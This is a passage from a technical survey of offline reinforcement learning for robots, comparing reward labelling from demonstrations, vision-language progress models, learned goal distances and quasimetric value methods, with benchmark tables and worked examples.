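| Labels | Locomotion, 9 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets | Adroit hand, 8 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 692.4 | 391.3 | 118.1 |
| OTR | 685.6 | 396.2 | 122.2 |
| AILOT | 732.8 | 427.9 | 162.2 |
| ReLOAD | 733.2 | 424.7 | 165.9 |

ReLOAD and AILOT score about the same, and both score higher than training on the true rewards. More accurate rewards cannot explain this advantage. On locomotion, 36 of the 41 points that ReLOAD gains over the true rewards come from the hopper and walker robots, for which wrong rewards can also work well. On the Adroit tasks, 153 of ReLOAD's 166 points come from the two pen-turning datasets, and it scored below 8 on each of the other six.

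Tuning may account for some of the rest. Chaudhary and Behera list a temperature of 6 for IQL's policy step on locomotion, where Luo and colleagues used 3. For AntMaze, they subtract 3 from every reward, while OTR subtracts 2. Subtracting a constant suits a maze whose episodes end at the goal, but choosing to do so requires knowing that about the task. Like OTR, they used the recorded episode with the highest true return as the demonstration.

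### Correcting a reward that is partly wrong

OTR and ReLOAD discard any rewards already in the log. In *Mind the Gap*, Li and colleagues keep them and learn a correction. Their method, reward gap minimisation (RGM), adds a term $\Delta r$ to the faulty reward $\tilde r$ and solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{\Delta r}\ D\big(d^{\hat\pi}\,\|\,d^{E}\big),\qquad \hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{d^{\pi}}[\tilde r+\Delta r]-\alpha\,D\big(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\mathcal D}\big).$$

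Here $d^\pi$, $d^E$ and $d^{\mathcal D}$ are the frequencies of each state-action pair under a policy, under the expert and in the log, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of frequencies are. The inner problem finds the policy that does best under the corrected reward while staying near the data. The outer problem adjusts the correction until that policy's frequencies match the expert's.

Neither problem requires running the policy. Solving the inner problem gives each recorded pair a weight $g(s,a)$, the ratio of the new policy's visits to the log's visits. This weight grows with the pair's advantage under the corrected reward. A classifier trained to tell the log from the demonstration estimates the corresponding ratio for the expert. If it gives a pair a 20% chance of coming from the log, the estimated ratio is $0.8/0.2=4$. If the faulty reward produces a weight of only 0.5 for that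 pair, training raises $\Delta r$ there to bring the weight closer to 4. The final policy clones the recorded actions, weighted by $g(s,a)$.

A grid world shows why keeping the old reward can help. The old reward correctly penalised squares on fire but wrongly penalised part of the expert's route. RGM removed the wrong penalty and kept the penalties for fire, including on squares the expert had never visited. A method that used only the demonstration could not have learned about the fires on those unvisited squares.

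On 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, the researchers flipped the sign of half the rewards, then of all of them. RGM had one expert trajectory for each task. The average scores were:

| Method | True rewards | Half flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| IQL | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| CQL | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |
| RGM | 54.1 | 52.0 | 41.9 |

RGM is clearly the best choice when half the rewards are wrong. When all of them are wrong, it hardly improves on behaviour cloning, which averaged 39.5. RGM's 12 printed scores in that condition average 44.4, slightly above the printed mean. With correct rewards, RGM does worse than the ordinary algorithms.

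CQL and IQL scored very differently here than in the survival-instinct experiments. On hopper-medium with negated rewards, for example, CQL scored 11.2 here and 89.0 there. Much of the gap is probably because those experiments deleted the falls and tuned on true scores, and without these steps a negated reward can severely harm performance.

RGM's results on sparse rewards are weaker than they seem. It scored 13.7 and 3.3 on two medium-sized ant mazes where TD3+BC, CQL and IQL all scored 0. But Li and colleagues left out the usual subtraction of 1 from every reward. Luo and colleagues report that IQL scores about 70 on such mazes with that subtraction.

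### Scoring video against a written instruction

A model that uses written instructions can score many tasks, whereas a demonstration describes only one. It takes the video so far and an instruction such as "stack the banana on the block", and predicts progress from 0 to 1. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model on about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus some 356,000 trajectories from Open-X, a public collection of robot data. The training target for frame $t$ of a $T$-frame video is $t/T$ if the instruction matches the video and 0 if it doesn't.

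These videos show only successes, so Zhang and colleagues make failures by reversing some of them partway through. For a 10-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, they might keep the first six frames and append frames 5, 4 and 3. The robot appears to grasp the cup and put it down again, and the targets rise to 0.6 and fall back to 0.3.

To label a log, the model scores every step, and the final step of each demonstration gets a success bonus. IQL then trains the policy. The resulting policies were tested on five tasks with a real two-armed robot, two included in the training data and three new. After offline training alone, they succeeded in 12% of trials on average, compared with 8% for policies trained with a rival reward model. An hour of online practice with the first reward model raised the average from 12% to 68%.

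*Robometer* provides a better offline test. It trains its reward model on more than a million trajectories, many of them failures, from people and 21 kinds of robot. The frames of a failed attempt have no obvious progress values, so the model also learns to judge which of two videos shows the instruction being carried out better. The researchers can generate these comparisons automatically, for instance by pairing a known success with a known failure.

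Without further training, *Robometer* labelled a mixture of expert and clumsy attempts at two tasks, recorded on a robot absent from its training data. Policies trained with IQL on these labels succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative, which was either a reward for success alone or the scores of *RoboReward*, a model that grades attempts from 1 to 5. *Robometer*'s labels worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, which reduces the value of a success 50 steps away to 0.005 of its full value, so a policy trained without intermediate rewards has almost nothing to learn from. Each result is the average of 20 trials with the best of three discount factors and the best policy saved during training, and choosing these requires running the robot.

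Most of these systems use predicted progress as the reward. An arm that holds the banana at 0.9 indefinitely collects a return of $0.9/(1-0.99)=90$, so if success ends the episode, the bonus for finishing has to outweigh this. *Grana* instead rewards the change in predicted progress. Holding the banana in place gives zero reward, and a drop from 0.9 to 0.4 gives −0.5. Its model trained on 200 mostly short tasks, and people marked the failures and recoveries in the training data. On 50 new tasks, its progress error was 20.7% lower than the best alternative's. The predictions also improved offline learning on tasks the model had never seen.

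A vision-language model can also replace the person who compares clips. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the model a task description and pairs of recorded segments, then train the policy directly on its comparisons. On simulated Meta-World tasks, this worked as well as or better than generating rewards with similar models.

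### Rewarding the look of success

Many progress models are trained on labels based on elapsed time. *Large Reward Models* (2026), for example, samples videos from 24 datasets at 11 evenly spaced moments and labels those moments 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This needs no annotators, but elapsed time can differ from progress, as in the T-shirt example, so the model may reward anything that looks like the later part of a video.

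The most common test does not detect this fault, because it checks only whether predicted progress rises steadily in successful videos. In *Robometer*'s ablations, the predictions of a model trained on progress alone had a correlation of 0.93 with elapsed time in successful videos, compared with 0.94 for the full model. But their scores for ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts were 0.31 and 0.64, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues found the same conflict when they gave their network the position of every frame. Correlation with time on new demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85, while the ranking score for policy attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71, probably because the network could infer progress from the frame number. Leaving out the reversed videos lowered the ranking score to 0.56.

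The resulting errors are easy to see in the videos. In the *Robometer* tests, *RoboReward*'s score stayed high after the robot had dropped the marker it was supposed to put in a holder, and it often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The wording of the instruction also affects the scores. When a long task was described only as "make coffee", *Robometer*'s own predictions stalled or fell while the robot was working correctly, but they rose steadily when the instruction listed the steps.

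## Using learned distances to a goal as rewards

People have to provide demonstrations and instructions, but a log already shows, without any labels, how many steps a robot took to get from one state to another. If it once took five steps, the second state is at most five steps away from the first. Goal-conditioned methods turn such facts into rewards for any goal, and the user only has to supply the goal, such as a photograph of the banana on the block.

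### Hindsight relabelling

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced hindsight relabelling with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Likewise, a failed attempt at stacking that ends with the banana beside the block is a successful attempt at putting it there. Changing the goal afterwards is legitimate because a goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not where those actions lead.

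Relabelling has a large effect when success is rare. In one test, each action flips one bit in a string, and the reward is −1 until the string matches a target. A standard algorithm solved this task for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. On three simulated arm tasks, DDPG failed completely without relabelling and succeeded almost every time with it. The most useful substitute goals were states from later in the same episode.

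Those learners were online, so they also produced real failures when they aimed at a goal and missed it. A relabelled log contains only successes, because relabelling assigns each recorded action a goal that it led to. A critic that rated all actions highly would therefore fit such data quite well.

### Actionable Models

Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021), in *Actionable Models*, supplied the missing failures artificially. Their reward is 1 on reaching the goal $g$, which ends the episode, and 0 before that. For a recorded transition, the critic's target is

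$$y=\begin{cases}1 & s'=g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a',g)] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At the same state, the method also samples an action $\tilde a$ that is not in the log, with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,\tilde a,g))$, and gives it a target of 0. This mostly selects the unseen actions with the highest current values, much as the CQL penalty does. The target of 0 amounts to assuming that a robot will miss the goal if it leaves the recorded path, unless another episode shows how to recover.

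Relabelling within episodes only teaches the policy to reach goals that a single episode reached. Goal chaining removes this limit by pairing part of an episode with a goal from anywhere in the log. If the episode does not reach that goal, the reward for its last step is the critic's estimate of reaching the goal from there. For example, one episode might end with the gripper holding an apple, and another might start with the gripper holding the apple and end with the apple on a plate. When the goal is the apple on the plate, the second episode raises the value of holding the apple, and chaining passes that value back through the first episode.

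Chebotar and colleagues trained one policy on over 800,000 episodes from seven real robot arms, recorded while other policies learned 12 tasks. The policy placed an object in a container in 66% of trials, compared with 8% when trained without chaining. Plain relabelling, without the artificial failures, never succeeded at the real tasks. The goal image has to match the current scene, so a user cannot ask for "any banana" by showing a photograph from another kitchen.

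Chaining still relies on a single reward at the goal, and Chebotar and colleagues note that the discount factor weakens this reward over long chains. With $\gamma=0.99$, success $k$ steps ahead is worth about $0.99^k$. If the goal is 10 steps away, a step towards it gives a value of 0.914 and a step away gives 0.895, a difference of 0.018. If the goal is 500 steps away, the values are 0.00664 and 0.00651, so the critic would have to be accurate to within about 0.0001 to tell the two steps apart. If the reward were minus the number of steps left, the same two steps would give −499 and −501, and the difference would be 2 at any distance.

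### Building a distance from the log

Mezghani and colleagues use a reward of that kind. They build the distance as follows:

1. Label pairs of states. A pair $(s_i,s_j)$ gets a 1 if both states come from the same episode and $0\le j-i\le\tau_{\text{reach}}$, and a 0 otherwise. The threshold $\tau_{\text{reach}}$ was between 2 and 10 steps, depending on the task.
2. Train a reachability network $R(s,s')$ to predict these labels. The order of the states matters, so $R(s,s')$ can be high and $R(s',s)$ low. A value of at least 0.5 counts as reachable.
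3. Select nodes for a graph. A recorded state becomes a node only if $R$ is below 0.5 in both directions between it and every existing node. This spreads the nodes evenly, even if the log contains thousands of visits to one corner.
4. Add directed edges. For each recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$, find the node from which $s$ is most reachable and the node that is most reachable from $s'$, and draw an edge from the former to the latter.
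5. Combine the graph with the network to get the distance and the reward:

$$d(s,g)=d_{\text{graph}}(s,g)+\big(1-R(s,g)\big),\qquad r_t=-d(s_{t+1},g).$$

The graph term is the number of edges on the shortest path between the nodes nearest to $s$ and $g$, again taking direction into account. A step that leaves the robot 3 edges from the goal with a reachability of 0.1 gets a reward of $-(3+0.9)=-3.9$. A step that leaves it 2 edges away with a reachability of 0.2 gets $-(2+0.8)=-2.8$.

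Far from the goal, $R$ is close to 0 for every state, so only the edge count distinguishes a good step from a bad one. Close to the goal, the edge count stops changing and $R$ makes that distinction. For a task where an arm pushes a puck, Mezghani and colleagues multiplied the local term by 100. With that weight, the rewards in the example would be −93 and −82, so the network would affect the reward far more than the graph does.

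Training pairs random transitions with random goals, and most of these pairs are barely related. Two augmentations add more useful pairs. Subgoal augmentation keeps the transition and adds copies of it with each node on the shortest path as the goal, so the policy also trains on nearer goals. Edge augmentation keeps the goal and adds recorded transitions that cross each edge of the path. If the path runs through nodes A, B and C, the policy trains on the original transition with A, B and C as goals, plus recorded moves from A to B and from B to C with the original goal. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm designed for online learning, then trains the policy without an explicit regulariser.

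### What the graph reward achieved

The experiments used three simulated tasks, with three training runs each:

| Task | Recorded data | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 10,000 episodes of 1,000 random steps | Random positions in four rooms |
| Two-legged walker | 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps from an exploration algorithm | 12 yoga poses |
| Arm pushing a puck | 10,000 episodes of 200 random steps | 500 random positions |

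Mezghani and colleagues compared their rewards with plain hindsight relabelling, relabelling with random actions as artificial failures, and their own implementation of Actionable Models, using the same policy algorithm for all of them. The graph reward gave the best overall results on every task. In the maze, Actionable Models reached goals only in the first room, which fits the argument about distant rewards. On the walker, the graph reward worked well for poses such as lying down and lunging but made no progress on the headstand. With the puck, plain relabelling placed the puck about as accurately as the graph reward but positioned the arm less precisely.

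The maze result is compatible with the success of Actionable Models on real robots, because the data differed. The rob
logs came from policies that were learning to grasp and place objects, while the maze log came from random motion, which rarely produces long, purposeful trips. The separate tuning may also matter, since the graph reward used a discount factor of 0.90 or 0.95 and the other methods used 0.99.

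When Mezghani and colleagues removed the graph and used only $1-R$ as the distance, the maze policy did worse overall, especially for the two most distant rooms, but slightly better for nearby goals. Making the network and graph directed improved the maze success rate by 11%, mostly for goals near the start. The walker shows more clearly why direction matters. In an undirected graph, every recorded fall can also be followed in reverse, and the shortest path to a headstand had the robot flip over backwards against gravity. The directed path had the robot get to its feet and then lean forward. Both augmentations helped on the walker, subgoals more than edges, and combining them worked best.

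All the tasks were simulated, and the method needs a log that covers most of the states a user might choose as goals.

### When minus the distance is a safe reward

Replacing a reward with a distance can change which policy is best, so it helps to know when it does not. Let $d^*(s,g)$ be the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $g$ in a world without chance. If one step leads from $s$ to $s'$, then going through $s'$ is one possible route, so

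$$d^*(s,g)\le 1+d^*(s',g).$$

The distance can therefore fall by at most one per step. A robot that starts at distance $D$ is at least $D-t$ steps away after $t$ steps, and exactly $D-t$ steps away if it follows a shortest path. Following a shortest path thus gives the highest possible reward at every step, so no other policy can have a higher return, whatever the discount factor.

The argument depends only on the order of the distances. Any reward that always rises as the true distance falls has the same best policy, so the best policy doesn't change if one edge of a graph stands for several steps, as long as edges are about equally long.

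Using the negative distance to the goal as the reward at each step requires that the robot can stay at the goal or that the episode ends there. Episodes also must not end for other reasons, such as a fall. From 10 steps away, the shortest path gives a total reward of $-(9+8+\dots+1)=-45$ before discounting. If a fall ends the episode, falling immediately gives about $-10$, so the best policy is to fall rather than walk to the goal.

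### How learned distances mislead

A distance learned from elapsed time depends on the behaviour in the log. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues defined distance as half the average number of steps a policy takes to get from one state to another and back. They trained it online and used it mainly to detect arrival at the goal, where a rough estimate of short distances is enough. Using such an average as a reward at every step can favour the wrong route. Suppose people always drove a robot briskly down a 10-step corridor but dawdled in a 4-step shortcut, where the average times left after each step were 30, 20, 10 and 0. If the penalty at each step is the average time left, the penalties total 45 for the corridor and 60 for the shortcut, so the robot learns to take the corridor. The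 average is also the same in both directions, so it doesn't reflect that climbing a cliff is harder than falling off it.

A graph corrects much of this, because its shortest path can combine the quickest recorded pieces of many slow journeys. But it makes the policy vulnerable to false edges. Mezghani and colleagues' method matches each recorded state to the most reachable node, even if no node is truly reachable, so it may match a state beside a thin wall to a node on the other side. If the graph has separate parts, the method also joins them at the pair of nodes with the highest $R$, even if the log contains no transition between those nodes.

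A single false edge in the graph can leave the policy stuck. For example, a robot at a wall may have a graph distance of 1 to a goal on the other side, when the real route is a 20-step detour along which the graph distance is 4. If the reward at each step is the negative graph distance and $\gamma=0.95$, waiting at the wall forever has a return of $-1/(1-0.95)=-20$ and the detour has a return of $-4\,(1-0.95^{20})/0.05\approx -51$, so the best policy is to wait. With $\gamma=0.99$, the returns are $-100$ for waiting and about $-73$ for the detour, so the best policy is to take the detour. A low discount factor makes training easier but makes this failure more likely.

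The argument fails when outcomes are random, even if the distances are exact. For example, a safe route might always take 10 steps, while a gamble takes either 1 step or 17 with equal probability. The gamble is faster on average, taking 9 steps. But the distances left after each step add up to 45 on the safe route, while on the gamble they add up to 0 half the time and $16+15+\dots+1=136$ the other half, an average of 68. Adding up distances penalises late arrivals roughly by the square of the time taken, so the reward favours the slower but more predictable route.

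### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, avoids these problems by adding to the true reward instead of replacing it. For a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any bounded function of the state, it adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

With $\Phi(s)=-d(s,g)$, the added reward is $d(s,g)-\gamma\,d(s',g)$, so a step towards the goal earns a bonus. Over a whole episode, each potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

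$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)=d(s_0,g).$$

The discounted total of the shaping reward depends only on the starting state, so it adds the same amount to every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged. From a distance of 3.9 with $\gamma=0.95$, standing still earns $3.9-0.95\times3.9=0.195$ per step, which adds up to 3.9 after discounting. Wandering in circles also earns 3.9 in total, as does going straight to the goal, which earns it early on. If episodes can end, the potential has to be zero at every state where they end. Otherwise, falling far from the goal and falling near it would earn different totals.

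In the example with the wall, the true reward might be −1 for each step until the robot reaches the goal. Waiting then has a return of −20, the detour has a return of about −12.8, and the false distance adds the same bonus to both, so the detour is again the best policy. The false edge can still slow down learning, because the first steps of the detour earn a penalty and the critic must learn that later bonuses offset it. The guarantee also applies to exact values, and a critic trained on limited data may never learn this.

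Hindsight relabelling already provides the true reward for any goal, so shaping could be added to it without any new labels. In their online arm tasks, Andrychowicz and colleagues instead replaced the goal reward with either minus the distance between object and target or the reduction in that distance at each step. Agents trained on these shaped rewards did not solve any of the three tasks, with or without relabelling. They suggest that penalties for moving the object the wrong way discouraged exploration, and some agents learned not to touch it. That explanation does not apply to an offline learner, which doesn't explore. They also suggest that reducing distance at every step is a different aim from having the object in place at the end, and this explanation does apply offline.

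### From a reward to a value function

If the distance to the goal is accurate, there is little reason to use it as a reward and train a critic to sum it over future steps. When every step has a reward of $-1$, transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the optimal value of a state $s$ is $-d^*(s,g)$, where $d^*(s,g)$ is the smallest number of steps from $s$ to the goal $g$. The policy can therefore choose the action that leads to the state with the smallest distance.

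Distances of this kind are quasimetrics. A quasimetric is never negative, is zero from a state to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality

$$d(s,g)\le d(s,w)+d(w,g),$$

which means that stopping at a waypoint $w$ never makes a trip shorter. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ between the two directions. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, proved that the quasimetrics are exactly the functions that can be (minus) the optimal values of a goal-reaching problem. A network that can only represent quasimetrics thus excludes a great many wrong answers without excluding the right one.

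Such networks are easy to construct. The one in several recent methods, the metric residual network (MRN), turns each state into a vector and includes a term of the form

$$\max_m\,\max(0,\ x_m-y_m).$$

For $x=(2,0)$ and $y=(0,1)$, the distance from $x$ to $y$ is 2 and the distance from $y$ to $x$ is 1. The triangle inequality holds for any vectors, whatever the network has learned.

Wang and colleagues' method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), then needs only one objective:

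$$\max_d\ \mathbb E_{s,g}[d(s,g)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,s')\le 1\ \text{ for every recorded transition.}$$

They compare it to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, so the distance between them is that chain's length. If one episode went from A to B in one step and another went from B to C in one step, the constraints and the triangle inequality limit the distance from A to C to 2, and maximisation pushes it up to that limit. This joins episodes without goal chaining or bootstrapping. Maximisation also pushes states with no recorded route between them as far apart as the network allows, which is a form of pessimism about missing data.

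In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. When trained on a log of random actions, only QRL recovered the true distances accurately. The same objective with a symmetric distance failed because climbing the hill is harder than rolling down it. Using a quasimetric network inside ordinary Q-learning helped only a little. Q-learning passes through the values of many imperfect policies before reaching the best one, and those values need not obey the triangle inequality. On D4RL's offline mazes, QRL beat the best other method by more than 37%.

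### Distances when outcomes depend on chance

QRL assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. If a portal sends the robot to the goal once in ten tries and into a dead end otherwise, a single logged transition to the goal is enough for the constraint to treat the goal as one step away. OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning, includes mazes with such portals. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (Kobanda, Radji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, when controlling a simple moving point, QRL succeeded in 84% to 86% of trials in large ordinary mazes but only 4% to 9% in the mazes with portals.

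Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, handle chance by averaging probabilities instead of counting steps. In their method, temporal metric distillation (TMD), $e^{-d}$ plays the part of a discounted probability of reaching the goal. Training combines these parts:

- A contrastive loss makes a state-action pair close to states that followed it in the log and far from states in other samples. On its own, this gives the distances for the behaviour policy.
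- A consistency loss moves $e^{-d((s,a),g)}$ towards $\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[e^{-d(s',g)}]$, which averages over the outcomes of an action.
- Another loss sets $d(s,(s,a))$ to zero, because choosing an action takes no time. By the triangle inequality, $d(s,g)$ can then be no larger than $d((s,a),g)$ for any action, so the best action determines the state's distance.

For the portal, with $\gamma=0.99$ and a dead end from which the goal can't be reached, the average is $0.1\times0.99$, so the distance is $-\log 0.099=2.31$. A step with a certain outcome adds a distance of $-\log 0.99=0.01$, so the portal is equivalent to about 230 such steps, and any safe route shorter than that is preferable. Myers and colleagues prove that repeatedly enforcing these conditions leads to the optimal distances if the data cover all states and actions.

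The table shows success rates (%) on some OGBench tasks. CRL uses only contrastive learning, and GCIVL is a goal-conditioned variant of IQL that learns only state values. With the short episodes, a method must join several to reach a distant goal.

| Task and data | Cloning | GCIVL | CRL | QRL | TMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium maze, short episodes | 29.0 | 12.3 | 36.2 | 18.0 | 68.5 |
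| Ant, large maze, short episodes | 3.4 | 18.5 | 10.8 | 18.4 | 37.3 |
| Ant, portals, exploratory data | 2.4 | 32.0 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 49.6 |
| Point, portals, short episodes | 31.5 | 44.4 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 29.3 |

TMD does far better than QRL on tasks where chance matters, as the theory predicts. But on the task in the last row, even behaviour cloning does slightly better than TMD, and GCIVL does much better without a quasimetric. Myers and colleagues used that task for their ablations, where removing the contrastive loss reduced performance most. The policy is also trained with a behaviour-cloning term whose weight has to be tuned for each environment, so these results don't come from the distance alone.

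### Longer steps through the log

TMD's consistency loss passes information back one step at a time, and small errors accumulate over thousands of steps. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, look further ahead. Their method, multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE), picks a waypoint $k$ steps later in the same episode and moves

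$$e^{-d((s_t,a_t),g)}\quad\text{towards}\quad \gamma^{k}\,e^{-d(s_{t+k},g)} .$$

In most updates, the number of steps $k$ is random, with an average of about 20, and is capped so that it doesn't go past the goal. In the remaining updates, $k$ is 1. The single steps keep the distances for neighbouring states consistent, and the longer steps spread information quickly across the maze.

The drawback is that the update counts all $k$ steps in the distance, even if the behaviour policy spent 40 steps on a trip that needs 10. This is the dawdling problem again, although enforcing the triangle inequality can still reveal a shorter route through other episodes. MQE therefore has a weaker theoretical guarantee than TMD. With a finite set of states and full coverage, its policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy, but not necessarily the best.

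In practice, MQE did much better than TMD. These are the success rates (%) on some OGBench tasks and the reported overall average. HIQL is a hierarchical method in which one policy chooses subgoals for another.

| Task and data | QRL | TMD | HIQL | MQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, short episodes | 49.7 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Ant, giant maze, short episodes | 0.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 35.1 |
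| Ant, colossal maze, short episodes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short episodes | 0.4 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 26.5 |
| Arm, puzzle, camera images | 0.0 | 9.8 | 60.1 | 17.9 |
| Overall | 9.8 | 13.0 | 18.7 | 36.3 |

Zheng and colleagues built the colossal maze themselves, and it takes up to 4,000 steps to cross. HIQL was better on most of the arm tasks that use camera images. The averages for QRL and CRL may be unreliable, because the published results give each method the same score and error margin on a humanoid maze, a two-cube task and a puzzle. This looks like a copying mistake.

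An ablation on the giant humanoid maze supports mixing step lengths. MQE succeeded in 26.5% of trials with the mixture, 22.1% without the extra single steps, 1.7% when every waypoint was 50 steps ahead, and none when every waypoint was one step ahead. Removing the requirement that choosing an action takes no time also lowered the success rate considerably.

Of these experiments, the real-robot test is the closest to learning from an unlabelled log. The policy trained on camera recordings of an arm moving one object at a time, and was then given a goal photograph showing several objects in place. Each task had 15 trials. MQE moved two objects correctly in 10 trials, compared with 6 for a method that aligns representations of states and goals, 4 for a goal-conditioned version of IQL and 1 for cloning. With four objects, MQE succeeded in 2 trials and the other methods in none. MQE also opened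 a drawer and put an object inside in 5 trials, compared with 1 for the next-best method. On single tasks the differences were small, for example 12 successes to 11 at opening a drawer. The benefit therefore comes mainly from combining behaviours that appear only separately in the log.

### Recent work on local moves and waypoints

Some newer methods, like Mezghani and colleagues' graph, use a network for short distances and a search for long ones. Kobanda and colleagues train a quasimetric and spread keypoints across the states in the log, using a force that pushes the points apart like electric charges. A separate classifier keeps the keypoints out of the walls. Without it, many drifted outside the maze, and the search could find short routes through regions that do not exist. At each step, the method finds the keypoint on the shortest path to the goal, and a policy trained for short trips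 heads towards it. With short episodes in the giant point maze, the method succeeded in 99% of trials, compared with 50% for QRL. In the mazes with portals, the method scored 43% and 35%, below GCIVL's 45% and 44%. Kobanda and colleagues tested only point mazes, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a robot arm or with camera images.

*NFTR* (2026) can identify good subgoals even when the learned distances are inaccurate, by comparing the detours that possible subgoals add. The detour through a subgoal $w$ on the way from state $s$ to goal $g$ is $d(s,w)+d(w,g)-d(s,g)$. If the direct distance is 10 and the two parts are 4 and 7, the detour is 1. The network's structure guarantees that the distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour is never negative.

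Other work improves the local constraints that determine the long distances. QRL constrains the distance only for moves in the log, and a later method, EikHiQRL, assumes that the robot can move equally fast in every direction. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, point out that neither approach suits a system like a car. A car cannot slide sideways, but it can turn, drive forwards, turn back and reverse, which leaves it slightly to the side of where it started. If each of the four moves lasts 0.1 time units, the shift in their simplified model is 0.01. Their method, ReQRL, uses the log to estimate which positions such sequences can reach within a short time, and limits how fast the distance may change in those directions. A separate term penalises distances that decrease towards a wall. On OGBench, ReQRL mostly outperformed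 QRL and EikHiQRL and matched or beat recent methods on many tasks. Its theory still assumes that the outcomes of moves are not random.

*Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) addresses dawdling for policies that learn from images. It fits short distances first, then uses them in bootstrapped targets for longer ones. Its loss penalises overestimates more than underestimates, so the learned distance moves towards the durations of the faster trips in the log. This could favour trips that were fast only by luck, the weakness that TMD's averaging was designed to avoid.

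It is still an open question how much structure to impose on a learned distance. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) warns that multistep quasimetric learning can suffer when its assumptions about distances do not fit the task. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even a symmetric distance, which is more restrictive than a quasimetric, helped value learning in some tasks. A symmetric distance can be a useful simplification when a robot can retrace most of its moves, but it is a poor choice for a walking robot that can fall over more easily than it can get up.

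## Changing the reward to keep the policy close to the data

Some reward changes act as regularisers and, unlike annotations, comparisons, demonstrations and distances, add no information about the task. They also matter when training on learned rewards, because a reward model can introduce them by accident.

### Adding a constant to every reward

The simplest change replaces each reward $r$ with $r+b$. If episodes never end, every optimal value rises by

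$$b+\gamma b+\gamma^2 b+\dots=\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $b=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that adds 100 to every value. The ranking of the actions stays the same, and so does the best policy.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that the shift can still change what a network learns from a fixed log. A new critic gives every action a value near zero. Training moves the estimates for recorded actions towards the shifted targets, but unseen actions have no targets of their own. Suppose a recorded action is worth −20 and an unseen one −30. Without a shift, the critic learns −20 for the recorded action and leaves the unseen one near 0, so the actor prefers the unseen action. With $b=1$, the recorded action's estimate rises to 80 and the actor prefers it. Starting every estimate at −100 without changing the rewards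 would have the same effect. A negative shift makes unseen actions look better, which suits an online learner that needs to explore.

Sun and colleagues tested constant reward shifts with BCQ and CQL on logs of 10,000 transitions. Positive shifts improved learning and negative shifts harmed it. With BCQ, shifts of 8, 20 and 50 all helped. CQL, which already lowers the values of unseen actions, was more sensitive to the constant. On hopper-medium a shift of 1 worked better than 8, while on walker-medium 50 worked better than 8. At $\gamma=0.99$, these shifts add 100 to 5,000 to the values. There is no theory for choosing the constant, so someone who cannot test the resulting policies has little basis for picking one.

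### How unseen actions get their values

The argument depends on the values of unseen actions staying near zero. This holds exactly when values are stored in a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, but in a network, raising one estimate also changes the estimates for similar actions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and assume only that values stay near zero for some actions very unlike the data.

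Suppose the network always gives an unseen action 0.9 times the value of the recorded one. In the example with $b=1$, the estimates are 80 for the recorded action and 72 for the unseen one, so the recorded action still ranks higher. If the factor is 1.1, the unseen action's estimate is 88, which is higher than the recorded action's 80, and a larger shift only widens the gap.

Factors above 1 are a realistic worry. Networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, tend to continue a trend in a straight line beyond their training data, according to *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025). Values that rise towards the edge of the recorded actions therefore tend to keep rising past it. On hopper-medium, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62 out of a possible 1, but the actions the critic rated highest averaged 0.95.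 Layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each hidden layer, reduced this only to 0.94.

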